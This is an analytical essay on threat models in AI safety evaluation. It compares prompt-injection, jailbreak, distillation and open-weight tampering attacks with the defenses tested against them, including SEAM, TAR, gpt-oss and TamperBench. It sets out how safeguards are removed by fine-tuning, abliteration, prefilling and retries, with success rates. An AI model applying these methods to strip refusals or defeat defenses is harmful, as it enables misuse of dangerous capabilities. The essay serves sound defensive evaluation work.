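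*RAISED* (2026), a defense for agents, limits its threat model to injections written without reference to the defended model. The team also tried an adaptive attack, but it found nothing to improve on and made no progress. They don't count this in the defense's favor because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Many of the near-zero attack success rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned came from less cautious papers.

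The problem extends beyond a few badly designed defenses. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeed more often than fixed ones against every type of defense tested.

### Testing the wrong attacker

The most systematic evidence for open-weight models comes from TamperBench (Hossain et al.), which tests 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks. Six attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one optimizes the input embeddings without changing the weights.

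Hossain and colleagues used a program to try 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, for each pair of model and fine-tuning attack. They discarded every combination that reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%, and kept the most harmful of the rest. The embedding attack needed too much computation for this search, so they ran it with fixed settings.

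The limit matters because a model can look harmful even after losing much of its capability. Without the limit, the version of Qwen3-8B rated most harmful under one attack scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

StrongREJECT scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. On all 21 models, the worst attack raised the average score above 0.74. Smaller tests on two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, gave scores of 0.88 and 0.93, so size did not obviously protect against the attacks.

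Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defenses' developers had published. The undefended model's worst score was 0.88, and CRL, a relative of circuit breakers, reached 0.87. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and most of the rest came from wrong answers.

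Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models themselves. Four of the defenses left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

One of their experiments comes close to a direct measurement of inflation, because it changes the attacker and keeps almost everything else fixed. They suspected that some defenses failed because their developers had designed them for weaker attackers. They therefore created a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, and tuned a defense called Booster against it. On Qwen3-8B, the weakened attack produced a score of 0.56 without the defense and 0.07 with it. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model in the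 experiment scored at least 0.82. Treating the score like a success rate gives

inflation ≥ (1 − 0.07) − (1 − 0.82) = 0.93 − 0.18 = 0.75

This is an estimate, since both scores come from the best attacks found rather than the best possible ones. But the model, judge and search procedure were the same for both.

The weakened attacker is plausible for a provider that sells fine-tuning, because the provider can limit the number of steps and a customer may have to hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones. Booster might protect that provider well. The result overstates robustness when someone uses it to justify publishing the weights.

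TamperBench itself may understate the risk for open-weight models. Its nine attacks do not include abliteration, and it excludes attacks that reduce a model's capability beyond a set limit, even though some attackers would accept a damaged model. The 0.74 is therefore a minimum for what attackers can achieve.

Some researchers leave out an attack because it defeats every defense they test. Brugere and colleagues excluded fine-tuning from their main evaluation of abliteration defenses but ran a small test of it on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. After 100 steps, every defense was within 0.07 of the undefended model, so they concluded that fine-tuning does not help distinguish the defenses. That is a good reason to omit it from a ranking, but anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know that fine-tuning defeated every defense tested.

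### The sum for SEAM

SEAM, the defense that makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, has enough published results for a worked example. In the main tests by Wang and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, the average harmfulness score after fine-tuning never exceeded 5.5% at any of five learning rates. An appendix adds an attack that the threat model leaves out, weight orthogonalization, which is another name for abliteration by editing the weights. It succeeded 98% of the time. Since anyone who can fine-tune the weights can also edit them, the real bundle includes both:

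Rob(fine-tuning) = 1 − 0.055 = 94.5%

Rob(fine-tuning and abliteration) = 1 − 0.98 = 2%

inflation = 94.5 − 2 = 92.5 percentage points

The sum mixes the average output of a classifier on one set of harmful questions with a success rate under a different test procedure. Comparing SEAM with the undefended model within each test avoids some of this problem. At the learning rate where SEAM scored 5.5%, the undefended model scored 80.4%, so SEAM reduced harmfulness by 75 points. Under abliteration, the undefended model's rate was 99%, and SEAM reduced it by one point. Wang and colleagues report this weakness and partly remedy it with further training on more varied refusals, which lowered the success rate to 36%.

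*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* allows a cleaner calculation, because it judged both kinds of attack with the same program on the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning succeeded 73.4% of the time against SEAM and abliteration 98.0%:

inflation = (100 − 73.4) − (100 − 98.0) = 26.6 − 2.0 = 24.6 percentage points

The result is much smaller because fine-tuning already works well here. The best fine-tuning attack succeeds at least 73.4% of the time on this benchmark, so the mismatch can account for at most 26.6 points. The rest of the gap from the original 94.5% must have other causes, such as a more effective fine-tuning attack, a different base model or a different measure. The first calculation would attribute the whole gap to the threat model if used alone.

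### The same model on a server

If a provider hosts the SEAM model and users can't edit the weights, the abliteration figures no longer apply. *Simple Attacks* gives results for several levels of access, with one judge and one set of questions (BeaverTails):

| Access to the SEAM model | Strongest attack measured | Success rate | Robustness at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat page | Plain harmful requests | 2% | 98% |
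| API that allows prefilling | One fixed opening phrase | 6% | 94% |
| Downloaded weights | One abliterated copy, chosen on other prompts | 58% | 42% |
| Downloaded weights | Best of 96 abliterated copies for each prompt | 73% | 27% |

A developer who tested prefilling and then published the weights would overstate robustness by 94 − 27 = 67 points, or by 52 if the attacker uses only one edited copy. That inflation is zero for a provider who keeps the weights on a server. A provider who also sells fine-tuning has to consider the 73.4%, although a tenth of the examples used in that attack were harmful, and the provider could try to detect them.

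The 98% is still only an upper limit, because the study did not test optimized prompts or human-written jailbreaks on the hosted version. Plain or fixed requests may reveal little, as with GPT-5 Mini, where a rate of 0% became 75%.

### Why errors for hosted systems run both ways

Researchers who test a bare model to learn about a hosted one often give their attacker too much capability. A provider may screen prompts, block answers and close the accounts of users who keep attacking. The attacker in a test without these safeguards doesn't have to get past them, so S_test contains a capability that S_real lacks, and the inflation can be negative. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, defenses that relied on the model eventually failed, while output filtering allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Testing the model alone would have made the complete application look far less secure against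 verbatim leaks than it was.

Closing accounts works differently, because it limits the attacker's budget. The human competition run by Nasr and colleagues gives an idea of the size of the effect. In one scenario with MELON and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of the submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without the defense. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance, the chance of at least one success would be

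1 − 0.996¹⁰ ≈ 4% after 10 attempts

1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 87% after 500 attempts

A provider that reliably stopped attackers after ten attempts would therefore face a very different risk from one that never noticed them. The calculation is crude, since skilled attackers do better than average and learn from their failures. Bans also depend on the provider detecting the attempts, and an attacker can get around them by opening new accounts or practicing on another copy of the system. Researchers who leave out bans may exaggerate the risk, but assuming that bans always work would be just as wrong.

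Fixed lists of prompts cause the opposite error. They contain attacks that worked on some earlier model, and developers may have trained the new model to refuse them. A real attacker who gets a refusal tries something else. According to Nasr and colleagues, a defense that stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often falls more easily than most once somebody tries new ones.

A study that runs a fixed list of prompts against a bare model can make two opposite errors. Leaving out the hosted system's filters makes the system look weaker than it is, while using prompts that don't adapt to the defense makes it look stronger. The errors may partly cancel, but nobody can tell which is larger without testing the deployed system against an adaptive attacker.

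### Which figures can be compared

Nasr and colleagues warn against subtracting success rates from different papers, even for the 12 defenses in their own study, because they followed each original paper's test procedure and the procedures differ.

The choice of judge alone can change a conclusion. *Simple Attacks* reports 73% for abliteration of the SEAM model with one judging program and 98% with another. Hossain and colleagues scored the same attacks with GPT-4o-mini and with a small model trained to imitate such scores. CRL left average harmfulness unchanged at 0.85 under GPT-4o-mini's scores but reduced it from 0.76 to 0.70 under the small model's. Automated attackers can also learn to fool a judge, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

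Results for one base model may not carry over to another. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the SEAM version of Llama-2-7B had a harmfulness score of 0.2%, while the SEAM version of Qwen2.5-3B scored 52.5%. Wang and colleagues would still count the Qwen result as a success because the model's general abilities had collapsed, but it would be a failure under a definition of success that didn't include such a collapse.

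The unit of measurement also matters. A StrongREJECT average of 0.74 could mean that about three quarters of the answers were fully harmful, or that all of them were moderately harmful. In the competition, the success rate was the share of submissions that worked. For the automated search, it was the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 queries worked. The first rate can be below 1% while the second is close to 100%.

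Papers also differ in how they pick the best of many attacks. Let s_i(x) be 1 if attack setting i succeeds on prompt x and 0 otherwise. One method chooses the single setting with the best average over all prompts. Another lets the attacker use a different setting for each prompt. The second figure is always at least as high:

max_i mean_x s_i(x) ≤ mean_x max_i s_i(x)

Hossain and colleagues use the first method within each attack, with a score instead of a 0 or 1. The main results in *Simple Attacks* use the second method, which is realistic only if the attacker can pick out the good answers.

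## Are open-weight models tested against the attackers they will face?

Developers who publish a model's weights rarely report attacking it the way a downloader could. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Most other published safety results are for the model as released, with its refusals intact.

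### What developers disclose

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of ten language models. They chose the most downloaded model from each of the ten organizations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as of October 15, 2025. They considered only organizations that had released a foundation model that year. The ten models include Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and gpt-oss.

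| Safeguard | Reports that mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model under tampering | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 |

They warn against treating the count as a scorecard, because a developer may have run a test without reporting it and the count doesn't measure the quality of the reported work.

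They also checked the reports for a group of image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes, and none mentions a tampering test. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Meta, which makes the Llama models, is not among the ten. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, found that Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but did not report its methods or results. Alibaba had published low compliance rates for Qwen-2.5 on requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. As far as the researchers knew, neither company had tried to remove the safeguards before testing. They found no safety evaluations from DeepSeek.

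Casper and colleagues suggest three explanations for the gaps in their table: developers don't use these techniques, use them without documenting them, or lack effective versions. A lack of effective techniques is a good reason not to train models to resist tampering, but a weaker reason not to test whether they do. Tampering tests have no standard procedure, but any developer who can train a model can also fine-tune it on harmful data and check how it behaves afterward.

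### Thousands of examples, hundreds of steps

Research on tamper resistance gives developers little to rely on. Casper and colleagues, like Hossain and colleagues, describe a large gap between the resistance that defense papers report and the resistance that other researchers measure. But Casper and colleagues give the reported figures in training examples (thousands or tens of thousands) and the other researchers' figures in training steps (several hundred), so the two are not directly comparable.

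Each training step processes a batch of examples, so

examples = steps × batch size

With 16 examples per batch, 300 training steps use 4,800 examples, so a defense that resists "thousands of examples" and one that resists "several hundred steps" may have withstood the same amount of training. TAR is a clearer case of overstatement because its developers stated both their original claim and the scaled-back version in steps.

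Even having to run thousands of training steps may not deter attackers. Casper and colleagues point out that this may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how hard it is to obtain the training data. A cautious developer would assume that attackers will remove the safeguards, and assess what the model could do for them afterwards.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

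OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the model's refusals and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They worked on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

OpenAI easily removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b using reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. In its model card, OpenAI also reports a test with known jailbreak prompts, in which gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 98% to 99% of the time. The two tests used different prompts and measures, but a reader who saw only the jailbreak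 results would not know how easily the refusals can be removed.

For biology, the team trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist questions. Some required it to find errors that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they gave the model a terminal and a browser and trained it on 264 exercises from security competitions.

The biology results depended heavily on whether the model refused to answer. The released model scored zero on detailed questions about creating biological threats because it refused them. The fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%, but it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

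Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology benchmarks and scored lower on the other three. In outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the two models were about equal on average.

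Training on hacking exercises made little difference. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses that the training did not fix, such as poor time management and trouble using tools.

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either area. Wallace and colleagues also found that on most biology benchmarks, some existing open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

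This reasoning does not rely on gpt-oss resisting tampering. The test gives the attacker everything that a downloader has, so it avoids the mismatch that weakens many claims about defenses. OpenAI had halved the amount of some biology material in the training data, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. The low estimate of risk therefore seems to rest mainly on how capable the model was, and little on any safeguard.

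### Which attacker did OpenAI assume?

The attacker in the gpt-oss test has technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This is far more than the attackers in most defense papers have. Wallace and colleagues exclude only attackers with the expertise and computing power to train a model of this quality from scratch.

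The attacker's budget alone may not justify that exclusion. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which could fit within the attacker's budget. The barrier must therefore be mostly expertise, data and the cost of failed attempts. But the exclusion does little harm here, because a group that can train its own equivalent of gpt-oss doesn't need to attack OpenAI's model.

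A more serious limitation is that the test shows only the highest score OpenAI reached, and a better attack could reach a higher one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, and that further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have added more knowledge. Attackers can also use tools and data that appear after the release. Casper and colleagues note that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies.

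OpenAI asked outsiders to look for weaknesses in the method. The AI evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. It added training data on protocol errors, wrote a new test whose answers the model could not have seen online, and tried more elaborate tools.

### Measuring a model with and without its safeguards

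A tampering test doesn't have to cost millions. Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organization FAR.AI, released free software that removes a model's safeguards and measures the difference. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability" as

E = c × a

where c is the share of dangerous requests that the model complies with and a is its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge. The safety gap is E without safeguards minus E with them.

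The compliance rate for biology, c, comes from 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons. To measure accuracy, a, the software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answer letters A to D, so a refusal does not count as ignorance. E is the product of a and c. Suppose a model answers 85% of the knowledge questions correctly. If it complies with 5% of dangerous requests, E is about 0.04. If tampering raises compliance to 95%, E rises to about 0.81, although the model knows no more than before.

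The researchers applied this to Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed safeguards by abliteration or by fine-tuning on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They also fine-tuned on 50 or 1,000 harmless examples to simulate a company accidentally damaging the safeguards. The largest Llama model needed separate code for fine-tuning, and they could not abliterate it.

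Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while versions with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. E stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models at every size, but it grew with model size once the safeguards were removed.

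A developer who tested only the released versions would therefore have seen no increase in danger between a small model and a model hundreds of times larger. Hossain and colleagues found that at least one tampering attack worked on each of 21 models, which suggests that the problem extends well beyond these two families.

The exact values of E are less reliable. A completely ignorant model that complies with every request would score 0.25, because guessing gets 25% of the multiple-choice questions right. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is only a proxy and may be too high if a model handles dangerous questions less well than harmless ones. Fine-tuning, unlike abliteration, also typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, a loss that did not show up in the multiple-choice scores.

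### One threat model for two kinds of deployment

Other researchers test open-weight models as if attackers could only type prompts. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, dated November 2026, describes an attacker without access to weights, gradients or the system prompt, and presents this as realistic for both commercial and open-weight models behind an API. The researchers tested only open-weight models, seven in total, and ran them all on their own machines.

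Each model received 250 prompts from five families, including role-play and disguised requests. A judging program rated 29.1% of the answers as at least partly harmful, but only 2.6% as fully harmful. Disguised requests, such as those written in ciphers or altered spelling, had the highest rate of at least partly harmful answers, at 62.3%, but few of the answers were fully harmful.

A system prompt that reminds the model to refuse harmful requests lowered attack success by 40 percentage points on both models tested, to 10% for Mistral-7B and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. A company that serves one of these models can keep the reminder in place, but a developer who publishes the weights can't stop users from removing it.

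The study therefore applies to users of a service that runs one of these seven models without other filters. Even for these users, its evidence is weak. The threat model lets the attacker revise a prompt after a refusal, but the researchers sent a fixed list and ran each prompt once. The main judge, Phi-4, is also one of the seven models, and the researchers had not yet checked its ratings against a reliable set of human labels. They describe their headline figure as provisional. The defense tests used a cruder judge with known errors and only 20 prompts per model.

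### Newer and more capable releases

The survey by Casper and colleagues ended before the open-weight releases of late 2026, such as Mistral Large 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, so it does not cover whether the developers of these models ran tampering tests. Amazon (2026) announced Ergo on December 1 with a table of twelve benchmarks for coding, science and professional work, none of which measures refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to tampering. Amazon may have run such tests and left them out, since the table is meant to show what the product can do.

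Amazon advertises that customers can run Ergo on their own hardware and customize it with their own data. An attacker needs the same two abilities to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, so a safety test that keeps Ergo's weights fixed would leave out a use that Amazon promotes.

The reassuring result for gpt-oss does not apply to these models, because it depended on gpt-oss being no more capable than o3. On a set of Amazon's own software tasks, Ergo scored 65.4, ahead of two hosted models of the previous generation, GPT-5.5 at 55.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 40.8. Programming skill is weak evidence of ability in biology, but it is relevant to hacking. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued. They also warned against considering only how much each release adds to existing models, since a series of small additions could eventually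 reach a dangerous level.

### What a business that hosts the model needs to know

Many companies that use open-weight models have good reason to test them with prompts alone. A bank that runs a model on its own servers wants to know what its customers, or strangers who plant text in documents, can make the system do. A black-box test of the complete system, with its filters and system prompt, shows this better than a test in which the attacker fine-tunes the model.

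*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduces guidance that Microsoft and Nvidia published in October 2026 to help these companies evaluate and control the risks of open-weight models in business. Microsoft and Nvidia urge companies to verify where a model came from before testing it and to add their own safety controls, according to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026).

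For *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), Scale AI, which sells AI training data and evaluation, gave one of Nvidia's open Nemotron models extra safety training, then tested it on 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that look similar. The risk score fell from 25.8 to 15.3, but the score for refusing harmless requests rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. An organization that hosts the model can use these scores to decide whether the added safety is worth the extra refusals. The scores don't measure what a criminal could do with the weights, and a criminal could download the version without the extra training anyway.

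OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss includes the adversarial fine-tuning test, which a developer needs when deciding whether to publish the weights. It also reports how well the model obeys a system message when a user contradicts it, which a company hosting the model needs to know. In a test where the user tries to extract the system prompt, gpt-oss-120b resisted 83% of the time and o4-mini 99%. OpenAI warns that companies may therefore find system messages less effective at preventing jailbreaks on gpt-oss than OpenAI does on o4-mini.

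Hosting companies can't ignore tampering altogether. A copy from an unknown source may already lack its safeguards, which is one reason to verify a model's origin. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards, so a company that adapts a model should repeat its prompt tests on the version it deploys.

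## How can a coherent set of attacker capabilities be specified?

A bank that hosts an open-weight model and the developer who published it face attackers in different positions, so they need different tests. A coherent threat model is easier to write by working out the attacker's capabilities from their position than by picking capabilities from a list of known attacks. The seven steps below are a proposal based on the coherence test and published templates, not an established standard.

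### Seven steps

1. Name who runs the model. It may be a provider, a company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers, or the attacker. If more than one of these will happen, each needs its own threat model.
2. List what the attacker's position grants. A chat page lets the attacker type messages and read answers. A downloaded weights file lets the attacker run, copy and change the model.
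3. Add everything the attacker could get from these capabilities within the budget. Someone who can fine-tune a downloaded model once can usually do it five times and keep the most harmful copy.
4. Give a reason for every exclusion: a barrier that stops the attacker, a cost the attacker can't pay, or a goal that the excluded action wouldn't serve.
5. List what the defender still controls at the time of the attack.
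6. Decide what counts as a successful attack before running any tests.
7. Limit the claim to the attacker in the tests, and put the important exclusions next to the claim.

Step 4 catches most contradictions. If the model runs on a provider's server, that is a reason to exclude editing its weights. Cost can justify excluding training an equivalent model from scratch, but not a small fine-tuning run if the same attacker can afford a long search for prompts. The attacker's goal can justify excluding changes to the attacker's own copy of the model when the attack has to work on someone else's copy, as in most prompt injection. If none of these reasons applies, a researcher can still leave the action out of the experiment, but the paper then can't claim that the defense protects against it.

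The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* helps with step 5 by sorting protections into system, access and maintenance safeguards. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful behavior out of a system, access safeguards keep attackers from using it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. Once a model's weights are public, only the system safeguards built into the weights still restrict people who download them, and only until those people remove the safeguards.

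AISI recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments and then judge whether all this is sufficient. The first statement should ideally name the threat actors and any assumptions about them. Developers can use steps 1 to 4 above to write that part.

Another template, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), matches types of attacker with their access, typical attacks and relevant defenses. One type is an insider or operator with privileged access to logs, prompts or deployment settings. This matters for step 1, because a server doesn't keep out the person who administers it. But a list of typical attacks can't replace step 3, which is to work out what attackers could do, not just what they usually do.

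The success criterion in step 6 needs to be independent of the defense. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defense blocks every answer that a judging program considers unsafe, and the researchers then use the same program to score the attacks. The defense gets a perfect score even if the judge is bad. Rando and colleagues also point out that a user can ask a model to repeat harmful text the user supplied. The output is harmful but reveals no meaningful new weakness, so counting it as a successful attack exaggerates the attacker's success.

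When the target is an agent, researchers can often check its actions instead of judging its text. Russinovich counts an attack as a compromise if the agent calls a tool of the attacker's choice with the attacker's content, or puts that content into a targeted field of a legitimate call. Russinovich does not count injected text that leaks into some other call as a compromise, but reports it separately. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses fixed checks of the simulated environment after each run to determine whether the agent carried out the attacker's actions.

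### Four attackers

The table applies the steps to four common cases. All four attackers know how the defense works, in line with Kerckhoffs' principle.

| Attacker | Allowed actions | Coherent exclusions | Tests required |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a chat page | Type any text, retry after refusals, open new accounts, practice on other models | Prefilling, changing the system prompt, filters or weights (the provider's server prevents these) | Skilled people and automated searches attack the complete system, with a realistic number of attempts |
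| API customer with prefilling and fine-tuning | Send requests from a program, write system prompts, prefill answers, upload training data, repeat jobs, query the tuned model | Abliteration, new layers, custom training code, removing the provider's filters (the server prevents these) | Harmful, disguised and harmless training data sent through the real service, followed by prompts and prefilling on the tuned model |
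| Misuser of downloaded weights | Prompt, prefill, fine-tune, abliterate, prune, rebuild the network, drop every wrapper, combine methods and keep the best copy | Training an equivalent model from scratch (cost), using an undefended original that the developer never released (barrier) | Several kinds of tampering, alone and combined, with varied settings and repeated runs, then a test of dangerous capabilities |
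| Third party injecting text into someone else's open-weight agent | Write web pages, emails or files, download the same model, compute gradients, practice on a private copy | Changing the operator's weights, system prompt, tools or filters (the operator's machine prevents this), editing the private copy as an attack in itself (goal) | Gradient-based, automated and human-written injections against the whole agent, scored by what the agent does |

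For the chat page, the difficulty is making the testers at least as strong as real attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out conditions for a hypothetical developer worried about novice attackers. The testers must be more competent on average than individual novices, have at least the same resources and information about the safeguards, and earn large sums when they succeed. The developer may patch the weaknesses they find but not otherwise train on their prompts, because the safeguards might then fit these testers too closely.

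AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains how to use evaluation results to make a decision. The developer estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then uses a risk model to estimate how many real attackers that effort would deter. This suits a hosted model better than a simple pass or fail. But the answer depends heavily on the risk model's other inputs, including expert judgments about attackers nobody has observed.

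Real attackers may also spend far longer on an attack than hired testers can. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests compensating for the shorter time by giving testers full knowledge of the protections or by loosening the protections during the test. Giving testers more knowledge keeps the test close to the deployed system. Loosening the protections can uncover weaknesses, but the test then measures the attack success rate against a weaker system than the deployed one.

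An API customer's capabilities can be more dangerous when combined. A small fine-tuning job might leave most refusals in place but make the model easier to steer with a prefilled opening, and testing the two features separately would miss this. The provider also has to decide which limits it will enforce. If it caps the number of training steps, the threat model can exclude longer runs, but only until the provider raises the cap. Few customers can now use both fine-tuning and prefilling, because providers have been withdrawing them.

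For downloaded weights, AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes worst-case capability tests with adversarial fine-tuning as a crucial step before release. It rates training data filtering and full-access audits, in which auditors can modify the model, as the two most important techniques. According to the paper, removable safeguards such as filters are still useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. However, a developer should not count them as protection against the misuser in the third row.

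The fourth attacker's knowledge needs two entries, one for access to the model and one for knowledge of the task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* makes this distinction. It treats full access to weights and gradients as the default for open-weight agents, since anyone can download the model. In one setting, the attacker also knows the user's exact request and details such as file names. An outsider may not know these, so a threat model can coherently exclude them, but the operator would then have to keep them private. An operator who has fine-tuned the model privately can also exclude exact gradients, although the attacker can still get approximate ones from the public version.

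In *AgentSecBench* (2026), this attacker can write or influence retrieved content and tool outputs, but can't edit the system prompt or the defense's code. An attack succeeds if the model reveals a protected marker, emits a particular override token or selects a forbidden action. The attacker also can't edit the benchmark's scoring code. That restriction keeps the experiment valid but has no counterpart in a real deployment, so it is worth listing separately from the limits on a real attacker.

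### How three settings change a verdict

The most detailed recent template concerns a different kind of attack. In distillation, an attacker sends prompts to a hosted model, the teacher, and trains a smaller student model on the answers. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, define the attacker by three things:

(Q, D, P)

Q is the query budget, the total number of calls to the teacher. D is the data budget, the number of different prompts the attacker has. P is the interface profile, which covers what the attacker can send, how the provider processes the answer before returning it, and what the attacker receives. The interface might allow prefilling or return token probabilities.

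Q and D are separate because good prompts are hard to produce in large numbers, while sending the same prompt again takes only another call. If Q is larger than D, the attacker can resend a prompt when the answer is wrong.

Libon and colleagues applied this to antidistillation sampling, a defense that changes how the teacher picks its tokens. The defense uses a small stand-in student to estimate which tokens would probably make a student worse, and favors those tokens. A setting called λ controls its strength. They kept the original study's models and its 5,231 school mathematics problems, and focused on settings where the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems. In the original tests, the defense lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% when the teacher's fell by 20%.

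The original attacker asked each question once and trained on whatever came back. Libon and colleagues made this attacker slightly stronger in several ways.

| Query budget | Interface | What the attacker does | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q = D | Text only | Trains on the raw answers | Large loss of accuracy |
| Q = D | Text only | Deletes repeated passages first | Much of the loss recovered |
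| Q = 2D or more | Text only | Also retries wrong answers | Almost full recovery at the three weakest settings of λ |
| Matched to an honest user | Text only | The same | Almost full recovery at the stronger settings |
| Higher multiples of D | Prefilling allowed | The same, and starts every answer with the word "First" | Almost full recovery at every setting in the range |

Anyone who receives the text can delete repeated passages on their own computer, with no extra access. Doing so was enough to make the student more accurate than if it had never trained on the teacher's answers. The original figure therefore overstated the defense's effectiveness even against the original attacker, so this part of the problem is a search gap. Adding queries or prefilling changes the attacker's capabilities, so those results measure the effect of a different threat model.

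The budget matched to an honest user is a neat answer to the question of how large Q should be. The defense also makes the teacher less accurate for paying customers, who will repeat their questions until they get a correct answer. An attacker with the same access has no reason to ask less often. If n is the number of tries a customer needs for one problem, then

Q = D × E[n]

Suppose each try succeeds independently with a probability of 70%. The average number of tries per problem is then 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so Q is about 7,500 queries for 5,231 problems. Real problems differ in difficulty, which raises the average. A stronger defense makes honest users query more often, which justifies a larger query budget for the attacker.

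The single prefilled word added about five percentage points to the student's accuracy. Some providers, such as DeepSeek, allow prefilling and others do not, so the same defense could work noticeably better behind one API than another. Libon and colleagues advise defenders to base budgets on what an attacker could afford relative to the next-best alternative, match the interface profile to the real API, retest when the API changes and report results for several threat models. Their evidence comes from one defense, one set of problems and one pair of models, but one defense is enough to show that a verdict can depend on these settings.

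Their framework counts calls and prompts but not what attackers do on their own computers, because the provider can't control that. This is sensible for hosted models. But an attacker who has downloaded the weights also runs the queries on their own computer, so Q has no natural limit and P has no restrictions. Limits for that attacker have to be set on computing time, training data and expertise instead.

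### What a rated safe can and cannot teach

The TL-15 rating for safes, which Qi and colleagues recommend as a model for limited claims, specifies the attacker's skill (an expert), tools (a few common ones) and time (15 minutes). The limit on tools causes no contradiction, because the rating doesn't imply that burglars never own better ones. A buyer with more to lose can choose a safe with a higher rating.

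Testers must still use the permitted attack methods well. In the study of TAR, fine-tuning with LoRA largely broke the defense, but only 2 of the 28 attacks used it, so the failure barely showed in the average across all attacks. A defense that fails against a common, permitted attack should not be rated secure because it resists most of the others.

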